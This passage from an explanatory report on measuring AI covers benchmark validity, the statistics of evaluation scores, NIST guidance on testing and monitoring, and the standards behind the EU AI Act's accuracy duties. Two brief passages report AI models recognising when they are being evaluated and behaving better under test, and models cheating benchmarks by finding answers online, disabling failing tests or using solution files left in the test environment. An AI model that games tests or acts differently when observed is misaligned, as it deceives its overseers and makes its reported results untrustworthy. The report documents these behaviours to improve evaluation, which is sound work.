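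### The promised repository and the OECD's catalogue

The shared repository promised in the Joint Roadmap would have been an obvious place to publish which metrics had worked in such tests. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council wrote that the repository "could augment the ongoing OECD efforts in the area". It is unclear whether the Council ever opened a repository of its own. The OECD has a public collection and names NIST and the European Commission among its partners, but it does not present the collection as the Council's repository.

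The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses "tool" for almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy. Technical tools include software that detects bias, procedural tools include risk management guidelines, and educational tools include training courses. The catalogue also contains metrics, which are often mathematical formulas, and "use cases" in which people describe their experience with a tool. It lists VDE's label as *AI Trust Standard & Label*. In June 2026, it added an entry for AI Energy Score, an initiative to rate the energy efficiency of AI models.

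Anyone can submit an entry for a tool or metric, including the company that sells it, and the OECD also collects entries automatically. It takes the software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that developers have bookmarked or copied most. The page gives the cut-off as the top 10% in one passage and the top 1% in another. For metrics, the OECD searches a database of research papers and their code. ChatGPT does some of the classification, such as identifying which OECD principle an entry serves, and the OECD then reviews the results for the software projects.

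Filtering metrics by popularity is practical, but popularity doesn't measure validity. Developers may copy a fairness toolkit because it is free and easy to install, and a metric can appear in hundreds of papers because earlier papers used it. A sound new metric for a rare problem, such as misjudged damage to thatched roofs, would have few users and might never pass the filter.

It is unclear from the OECD's own description how thoroughly it checks entries. The OECD says its Secretariat vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", and says on the submission form that this happens before publication. Yet the same site carries a disclaimer that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". Most likely, staff check whether a description is accurate and free of advertising, but not whether the tool works. The OECD also invites updates twice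 a year and removes initiatives that nobody has updated for two years, but a bad one can stay listed if someone keeps updating it.

Vendors can make a listing sound like more than that. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and bias audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and introduced the list as "the approved tools". A buyer who read the announcement without the disclaimer could easily think the OECD had tested them.

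User experience could fill part of the gap, but some entries have none. The OECD's entry for *ISO/IEC 22989:2022*, the core international AI vocabulary, has a short description and no use cases. To judge a metric, the insurer's staff would also want to know which quality it is supposed to capture, on what kinds of system and data somebody has tested it, how much the result varies when another team repeats the measurement, and whether it has predicted any harm outside the laboratory. A catalogue that required answers to those questions would be much shorter than the OECD's, and researchers could use its blank fields to decide where to start.

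## Do current AI tests measure what they claim to measure?

People who publish AI tests often leave similar questions unanswered. Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers usually name a benchmark after an ability, such as reasoning, and use the scores to compare models. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores measure the ability it is named after, and researchers have now measured how often benchmark authors check this.

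### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read the articles closest to their own fields, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each one.

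They found weaknesses at every stage:

- **Definition:** 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. Definitions of "harmlessness" were among the contested ones.
- **Tasks:** fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe.
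- **Sampling:** 12% took all their questions from whatever data were easy to get, and another 27% took some of them that way.
- **Statistics:** only 16% estimated the uncertainty of the scores or used a statistical test to compare models.
- **Evidence:** 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared the models with people.

A test can overstate a model's ability if its questions use convenient numbers. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on these problems may still fail on the same kind of problem with larger numbers. The required answer format can also distort a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required some answers in a structured format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. A correct answer with a misplaced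 bracket may get no credit, so the score partly measures formatting.

The review recorded what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid without published evidence. The experts' ratings were only moderately consistent. For the 46 articles reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference of a few percentage points between two findings therefore means little, but more consistent ratings would be very unlikely to raise the 16% to a majority. The sample consists of academic benchmarks from before 2025, so it is weaker evidence about the private tests that companies and governments run.

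A more basic problem is that some research confuses trustworthiness with users' trust. Mehrotra and colleagues found 241 conference papers that used the word "trustworthiness", but only 43 met their criteria for engaging with the idea, and some of those still made this mistake. If a team asks patients whether they trust a diagnostic program and publishes the result as the program's trustworthiness, surveying 10,000 patients instead of 100 would measure their trust more precisely but still wouldn't show whether the program deserves it.

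### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark with a clear name and sensible questions can still mostly measure something other than the quality it is named for. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general capabilities and with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety.

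These benchmarks may still have something to do with safety despite the correlation. A medical chatbot that knows more medicine, for example, probably gives less dangerous advice. But the correlation makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Children learn more words as they get older, which doesn't make a vocabulary test less useful. However, a school cannot take credit for two years of rising scores without comparing its pupils with others of the same age. Similarly, a developer that claims its safety work succeeded needs to compare its models with others of about the same general ability.

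Statistical methods can help to separate a specific ability from a general one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the simplest, the latent factor model, which can be written for one benchmark as

*x* = *λf* + *ε*

where *x* is a system's score, *f* is its hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and *ε* is everything else that affected the score. Benchmarks of one ability should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities. Correlations of 0.9 among four mathematics benchmarks would look impressive, but if each also had a correlation of 0.9 with a history quiz, the shared factor might be general knowledge or simply the size of the model.

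Since 2024, researchers have also found a problem that could make safety scores wrong as well as hard to interpret. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) cites direct evidence that advanced models can detect when they are being evaluated and what the evaluation is for. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its score does not describe how it behaves with customers. The paper treats this as a severe case of Goodhart's law, an idea from monetary policy that a metric stops tracking the goal behind it when people optimise for the metric.

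### How precise is a score?

A valid benchmark can still rank two systems in the wrong order if its margin of error is larger than the gap between their scores. A system that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 0.028. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 5.5 percentage points either way.

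Benchmark writers can easily produce questions by changing the names or numbers in old ones. Suppose the 200 questions are 40 groups of five near-copies, and the system gets each group either all right or all wrong. The test then contains only 40 independent results. The standard error becomes √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or 0.063, and the margin of error grows to about 12 points.

Most near-copies are less alike than that. When questions come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large as for independent questions. With five questions to a group and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, and the margin is about 9.6 points.

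The wider margin can change a buyer's decision. Suppose a rival scores 70% on the same benchmark. If all 200 questions are independent, the margin on the 10-point gap is about 8 points, so the first system is probably better. If they are 40 groups of identical results, the margin is about 19 points, and the test does not settle the matter. (Both figures treat the two systems' results as unrelated. If they tend to fail on the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a smaller margin.)

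A margin of error also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes **benchmark accuracy**, a system's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from **generalised accuracy**, its performance on all similar questions the benchmark could have included.

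Two invented systems show the difference. Both average 80% on 200 independent questions. System A always answers the same 160 correctly and always fails the other 40. System B has an 80% chance of success on every question, every time. The table gives their margins in percentage points:

| What the tester wants to know | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 | 5.5 |
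| Benchmark accuracy, ten runs | 0 | 1.8 |
| Generalised accuracy, one run | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Generalised accuracy, ten runs | 5.5 | 1.8 |

The tester learns nothing new about system A by running the benchmark again, and would need new questions to find out whether it does as well elsewhere. For system B, more runs are as useful as more questions.

Real tasks differ in this way too, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical statements are valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator with money for 1,000 more answers should therefore put more of it into new questions for the table task, and more into repeated runs for the logic task.

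NIST also found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer can then truthfully report that its model scored higher on the benchmark, even though a buyer has no good reason to expect it to do better on similar questions.

### Separating difficulty from ability

An average score mixes how capable a system is with how hard its questions were. Keller and colleagues propose separating the two with a generalised linear mixed model, a method that other sciences use widely and AI evaluators seldom do. A simple version is

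ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The method estimates a value of *a* for each system, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. It can therefore estimate generalised accuracy by averaging the chance of success over that population.

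In the next table, each step up in difficulty divides the odds of success by four. System Y's odds are 2.25 times system X's at every level.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| System Y | 97% | 90% | 69% |

Suppose one laboratory tests system X on equal numbers of easy and medium questions, and another tests system Y on equal numbers of medium and hard ones. X has the higher average, 87% to Y's 80%, but Y does better on the medium questions, which both systems answered. The statistical model uses these shared questions to estimate how much harder Y's test was, and ranks Y first.

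NIST tried the method on 22 advanced language models and three benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from a plain average, but had narrower margins of error. It also estimated how hard each question was for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of advanced science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly hard. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty, so either people and language models find different questions hard, or the labels were poor. Evaluators can also use the difficulty estimates to find suspicious questions, since a question that every strong system fails may have a wrong answer in the key.

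The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. In the simple version above, a question hard for one system is hard for all, which would be wrong if one had trained mostly on chemistry and another on law. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

No statistical model can make up for questions that represent the wrong thing. Generalised accuracy means accuracy on the wider population of questions "similar to" those in the benchmark. If the benchmark questions all come from one revision website, that population is the kind of question that appears on that website. A narrow margin of error around that figure would not help a hospital that wants to know how a system deals with patients.

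### Choices that change the result

Testers also make many practical choices before they have scores to analyse. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on these choices, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft has a glossary and three groups of practices: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Two weeks later, the international network of government AI institutes published its own list of practices and open questions. According to NIST, the network's members had worked towards a preliminary consensus with industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025.

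In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science developed these ideas in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that still cites the January draft of AI 800-2. The guide recommends that evaluators state why they are testing, define the construct in advance, and justify their choice of tasks and metrics. Several of these recommendations repeat the checklist from Bean and colleagues' review almost word for word. Following them would fix many of the omissions that the review found, though evaluators could still give weak justifications.

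The network also wants evaluators to document their choice of scoring rule. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each programming task on any attempt, and gets five attempts at each. It solves about 97% of the tasks at least once, 50% on an average attempt, and 3% all five times. The first figure is useful for judging whether the system could ever help with a cyberattack. A company that will run the system's programs without checking them should use the last.

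Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a system until it performs well. If they do this with the same questions they use for the reported score, the score will be too high. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions, typically with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score. At 80% correct, the margin of error would be 10 to 12 points, about as bad as in the example with near-copies. The network notes that these shares are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more. A small benchmark may not have enough questions for both tuning and scoring.

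Many evaluators let one language model grade another's answers. The network recommends comparing these grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation draws evaluators towards qualities that are easy for a machine to score. For example, a hospital might evaluate a program that drafts discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what treatment should follow. Software can check whether a letter lists every drug, but checking whether the doctor would notice which drug had changed is much harder to automate.

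Some high scores result from cheating. Models have found benchmark answers online, disabled tests their work was failing, and used solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access, read records of what the model did, and keep the questions secret so that developers do not train on them. Outsiders then cannot inspect the questions to judge whether they measure the right thing. A trusted third party could inspect them, but everyone else would have to rely on its opinion.

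The documents also differ in vocabulary. NIST's draft uses "performance optimisation" for what the network's guide calls "capability elicitation". The guide uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. Two laboratories that each report "three evaluations" may therefore have done very different amounts of work. The network left other questions open, including which steps a laboratory with little money should prioritise and how to detect that a model has recognised a test without saying so.

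### Measuring systems in use

Careful testing before release can still miss rare failures. If a hospital checks 300 draft letters and finds no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 3 divided by the number of cases when no errors are found. At a hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 dangerous letters. Results may also get worse after release, when the hospital introduces a new drug database or when doctors become so used to good drafts that they stop reading them.

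Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, studied how organisations look for such problems. This NIST report, AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
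- **Operations:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether people find it transparent and of high quality.
- **Security:** whether it withstands attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows the relevant rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

The categories help a hospital notice what it has not been monitoring, but they are not metrics. Its engineers could measure consistent service within a week by recording when the letter program is unavailable. Measuring "human flourishing" would require defining it and validating the measure, as it would for fairness. Rao and colleagues describe the area's methods and common terminology as nascent, and mainly document the gaps. Workshop participants repeatedly called for more guidance, including on field studies and incident tracking.

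Monitoring can reveal that patients are returning to hospital more often, but it cannot easily show that the letters are the cause. A randomised trial could, for instance by letting half the wards use the program and comparing the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials in which people do a task with or without AI. Two threats to these trials need particular attention. Members of the comparison group may use an AI system anyway, and the developer may update the model halfway through, so that early and late participants use different versions.

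The same work found that leading organisations use "uplift", the usual word for what such trials measure, in conflicting ways. The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has applied it to gains from one version of a model to the next. Averaging figures across these uses would be meaningless, because an "uplift of 20%" could mean that students wrote better essays, that novices got further with a dangerous experiment, or that a new model beat an old one with no people involved.

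### Four terms and a kit for building tests

NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a standard for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that could settle some of this vocabulary. NIST calls the outline a "zero draft" because it is meant to give standards committees a starting point. The outline treats evaluation as the general activity, verification and validation as two purposes it can have, and testing as one way of doing it. The definitions below are condensed, and the examples are for the letter program.

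| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining how far something meets documented criteria, using a documented method | Comparing three vendors' programs |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specification | Checking that every letter has the ten sections the hospital ordered |
| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of the intended use | Checking that family doctors can safely continue treatment from the letter |
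| Testing | Measuring defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | Counting wrong doses in 500 letters |

A program could pass verification but fail validation if the hospital forgot to ask for a section on allergies. The outline also includes planned definitions of measurement error and of the validity and reliability of an evaluation method. These would fill a gap, because the EU-US list had no term for consistent measurement. NIST accepts that some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria, and suggests that evaluators sometimes assess a broad concept, such as user satisfaction, without breaking it down into automated metrics.

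Progress has been slow. NIST asked for comments by September 2025, and on 30 July 2026 its project page still had only the outline, although a companion draft on documentation had reached its first full version (NIST). The finished text would go to the American committee that takes part in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI. That committee could propose it as a new project, and SC 42 could then change or reject it.

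NIST has meanwhile drafted a method for designing evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft, numbered AI 200-2, in August and invited comments until 6 October. An organisation that follows the method builds its own "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. A hospital could apply them to its letter program like this:

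1. **Articulate and organize.** The hospital writes down its objective: family doctors should be able to continue each patient's treatment safely.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides that this depends on correct drug lists and on letters that doctors can understand, which become two Blocks. It then plans an Event in which 20 family doctors work from sample letters, and chooses a Tool that compares each drug list with the patient's record.
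3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the session and the software, and collects the data for each Block.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It asks what the results support. Perhaps the drug lists were correct in 99% of letters, but the doctors overlooked a changed dose in one letter out of eight.

A benchmark of medical knowledge would not have revealed either result. The hospital should also use the last stage to identify what it left out, such as letters about children. Marks, a technology risk consultant, reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions. He expects auditors and executives to press for a standard version anyway, until "passing TEVV" becomes another formality. The hospital could protect itself by having someone outside the project write the objective, because a team that writes its own can choose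 one it has already met.

### Tailored tests or comparable ones?

A test tailored to one use tends to be more valid for that use, but its results are harder to compare with those of other tests. Suppose a hospital in Leeds finds that 96% of one program's letters are safe, and a hospital in Lyon finds that 91% of a rival program's letters are. The Leeds test used patients taking one heart drug each, while the Lyon test used cancer patients taking a dozen drugs. Each result is useful to the hospital that ran the test, but the two figures don't help a third hospital choose between the programs.

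Much of industry likes flexibility. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed NIST's plan for an overarching framework. But in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. Its request is understandable, because a model with millions of different uses has no single intended use to validate it against.

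Flexibility also lets a vendor choose a test that its product will pass. A common benchmark limits that freedom, but it gives every vendor the same target to optimise for. The right choice depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a program needs the tailored test, even though nobody else can use the score. A health ministry comparing 40 programs, or checking whether they have improved over three years, needs some measurement that stays the same.

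The two approaches can share parts. The network recommends that evaluators score answers the same way whenever they compare systems, but lets them vary the instructions to find the best each system can do. NIST launched a program in July 2026 that uses the same scoring across subjects. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers and other experts can contribute data and tasks, and that NIST tests leading models on them without letting developers see the data. A group of hospitals could contribute difficult discharge cases and get comparable results for several models, but they would still have to test how their own doctors use the letters.

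Shared questions offer another way to link different tests. Keller, Steed and Bergman acknowledge in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations is still an open problem for NIST's AI centre. School examiners have long dealt with a similar problem by putting some of the same questions, known as anchors, in different exam papers. Leeds and Lyon could each add a common set of cases to their own, and a statistical model like the one in AI 800-3 could use the common cases to estimate which hospital's test was harder.

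The link would be only as reliable as the shared cases. With 50 shared cases and a score of about 80%, the margin of error on the shared part alone would be 11 points. With 250 it would be 5 points, but doctors would have to review five times as many letters. The hospitals would also need to check that the shared cases were equally difficult in English and French. Vendors would gradually learn what the cases contain, so the hospitals would have to replace some every year while keeping enough old ones to connect each test with the last.

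## What happens when the law depends on these definitions and metrics?

The EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, and a company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that sell these systems in the EU will have less freedom to change their metrics than a hospital that tests a letter-writing program for its own use, which can switch whenever it finds a better metric.

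Suppose a company sells a program that marks essays in a national school-leaving exam. The Act classes systems that evaluate what students have learned as high-risk, so the company needs to know how accurate its program has to be.

### Duties that need a number

Article 9 of the Act requires the company to test the program before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 15 requires the program to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life. The company must also state the program's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies a metric or a figure. Instead, Article 15 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

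The choice of metric can decide whether the program meets the threshold. Suppose experienced examiners would pass 800 of 1,000 test essays and fail the other 200. The program wrongly fails 24 of the 800 and wrongly passes 30 of the 200. It is right about 946 essays, so it meets a threshold of 90% accuracy. But it fails 3% of the essays that should pass, which is too many if the threshold for that error is 2%. Because the company has to choose before the test, it can't set the threshold to fit the results, but it can still choose an easy one.

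The word "probabilistic" is also open to interpretation. If the company had set a limit of 3.5% on wrongly failed pupils, the measured 3% would be below it. But with 800 essays, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be 4.2%. Article 9 doesn't settle whether the company could call that a pass or would have to test more essays until it was confident that the true rate was below the limit.

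EU law can be much more exact. The directive on measuring instruments limits the error of a petrol pump to 0.5%, and Recital 74 of the AI Act, which explains the duty of accuracy, refers to that directive. One limit works for petrol pumps because a litre is the same at every station. The AI Act covers systems as different as exam markers and power grid controls, so any single figure would be needlessly strict for some and dangerously lax for others. Lawmakers therefore tied the required level of accuracy to each system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and relied on technical standards to fill in the details.

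### From a vague duty to a test

After JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has drafted a standard that the Commission requested, national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials review the substance of each finished standard and submit it for citation in the EU's Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law. The duty of accuracy is still near the start of this route:

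| Step | Who acts | Accuracy, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Parliament and Council | An "appropriate level", with no figure |
| Request for a standard | Commission | Made in 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | A separate project since August 2026 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Not yet |
| Review and citation | Commission | Not yet |

Following a cited standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity", which can cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's 2025 request. A regulator who doubted the exam program would then have to show that it falls short. If the company chose another route, it would have to show that the program complies.

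The standard matters more because no outsider has to inspect the exam program before it goes on sale. Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including education. But makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor unless they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications in full.

### What the drafts require for accuracy

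JTC 21 first planned to cover five of the requested subjects in one trustworthiness framework: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* appealed for experts to help with the last two. The committee later split the framework into parts, and the numbering became confusing. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, directs companies to Part 2, "Accuracy and Robustness", but by July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as transparency and had no part for accuracy or robustness.

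In the *AI trustworthiness framework*, accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5. Work on both began on 4 August 2026, according to the project pages of DIN, Germany's standards body. Another DIN page still gives Part 2 its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below it is entirely about transparency. A Spanish company that looked up the part its regulator recommended would find the wrong subject.

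Part 4 will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector, according to StandICT.eu. No public draft appears to exist yet, so numerical thresholds can't be ruled out, but they are unlikely because a document for every sector can hardly set one for a use as specific as essay marking. More specialised standards may explain how to measure accuracy. JTC 21 is preparing one on evaluating computer vision, and its international counterpart is preparing one on language systems. Neither title indicates that the standard will set a minimum level of accuracy.

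The best evidence about thresholds is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that JTC 21 sent out for enquiry in May. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers need a policy for setting them, a test plan, and a file of records. They must judge both the risk remaining from each hazard and the overall remaining risk.

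The exam company could therefore set its own limit of 3% on wrongly failed pupils, and justify it with evidence that human examiners wrongly fail 4%. An auditor could check that the company set the limit in advance, gave reasons for it and met it, but the draft contains no figure the auditor could use to show that 3% is too high. Pupils might still reasonably object that a human examiner can explain a mark and the program can't. In practice, a legal duty to achieve an outcome would largely become a duty to follow a process.

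The draft also defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. This protects companies from having to adopt every experimental method. But because AI advances quickly, it could also let the exam company defend a level of accuracy far below that of newer programs.

Standards can be more demanding without setting one number for everybody. The draft on logging, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, bases its requirements on the possible harm. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. Drafters could treat accuracy the same way, for instance by requiring a larger test and a stricter limit where pupils cannot retake the exam.

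### Why JTC 21 did not simply adopt ISO's definitions

Using international texts would have saved time, and CEN had already adopted the core AI vocabulary "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice reproduced by iTeh Standards. But in 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, takes part in the committee's meetings. JTC 21 also began its own standard on quality management, although ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management.

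The main difficulty was that the concept of risk in ISO 31000 centres on an organisation's objectives. Wrongly failing 3% of pupils may hardly affect the exam company's objectives if it has a ten-year contract and pupils cannot sue it. The AI Act, however, is meant to protect the pupils' health, safety and fundamental rights. The European draft therefore states that it is not for managing risks that organisations face, and it covers ISO 31000 only in a non-binding annex.

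Yet the draft borrows heavily from other ISO texts. It takes its definition of risk management from an ISO and IEC guide on medical devices, and its definition of verification from ISO's quality vocabulary. Medical device standards already dealt with harm to patients rather than harm to the manufacturer, so their terms needed little change. The divide was between two traditions within ISO, one concerned with managing organisations and the other with product safety.

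The Act does not define harm, and the product safety tradition had no definition that included rights. JTC 21's drafts define harm as injury or damage to people's health "or interference with fundamental rights". A note adds that the interference can be intangible and counts whether or not the person knows about it. A pupil marked down because of her ethnic origin would therefore have suffered harm even if she never found out. The drafts are narrower on property and the environment, where damage counts only if it can go on to affect people's health or rights.

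Copying a definition from the Act can also change its meaning. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to obligations under EU law, but the risk management draft replaces this with "applicable regulatory requirements", which could include national or foreign rules. The draft's source note cites the Act and mentions only the removal of the words "means an", so a company that relied on the note would not realise that the meaning had changed.

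### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but most of the standards were not ready. Lawmakers responded with the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for education or recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
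| Safety components of regulated products, such as toys or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally known, lawmakers attributed the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies to delays in the standards and in the national authorities and arrangements for checking compliance. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, likewise explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the postponement is meant to give companies standards, guidelines and common specifications before the duties begin.

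These statements explain why the law was late, but not why the standards were. One probable reason is that the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so drafters had to write requirements for a text that kept changing. Developing two of the main standards without ISO and IEC then required more original work, and the appeal for experts suggests that the committee lacked people to do it.

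To save time, CEN and CENELEC put unrelated AI projects on hold in autumn 2025, asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of already active experts, and allowed publication without a final formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive (ETUC, 2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". Several committee members warned that it could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

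One standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has since completed the whole process. It was adopted on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard specifies how a provider should organise its work. It is a milestone, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything", but it sets no limit on how often the exam program may fail deserving pupils.

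The new deadlines may still be too early. The logging standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes about three months, as it did with the quality management standard, EN 18286, companies will have about three months to apply the logging standard before the December deadline. The accuracy standard will probably come later. JTC 21 had approved the EN 18286 project by September 2024, and the standard took about 25 months to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, an accuracy project begun in August 2026 would get there in September 2028, nine months after the exam company's duties begin. The drafters may go faster this time, since they can skip the formal vote and build on earlier work on accuracy.

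The Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC explained in December 2025. That would have spared companies from complying without guidance. But it would also have let a slow committee postpone the law, giving anyone who benefited from the delay an incentive to slow the work. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but some duties may again take effect before their standards are ready.

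The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Cooley notes that the exemption applies to a whole type and model, so the exam company could keep selling the same version after December 2027.

Another amendment makes some fairness metrics easier to calculate. Checking whether the program marks pupils from an ethnic minority too harshly requires knowing which pupils belong to that minority, and EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use this data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, so an exam board could check for bias itself where strictly necessary.

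### Who should decide what is acceptable?

A seemingly technical limit on wrongly failed pupils determines how many young people may lose a university place through no fault of their own. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this kind of objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the Commission proposed the law. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in standards bodies, which are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights.

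The risk management draft partly supports them. It has an annex on setting criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights, so a technical committee is advising on such questions. But because the committee doesn't set the acceptable levels itself, the provider makes the final choice, though it has even less claim to decide for the public and has money at stake.

Rights also fit poorly into a method designed for product safety. A toaster manufacturer can accept that one toaster in ten million will burn somebody, because no design removes every risk. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right needs a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. A pupil who lost marks because of her ethnic origin has a valid complaint however rare the fault is. If she discovers what happened, she can still rely on equality law, because the presumption of conformity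 covers only the AI Act.

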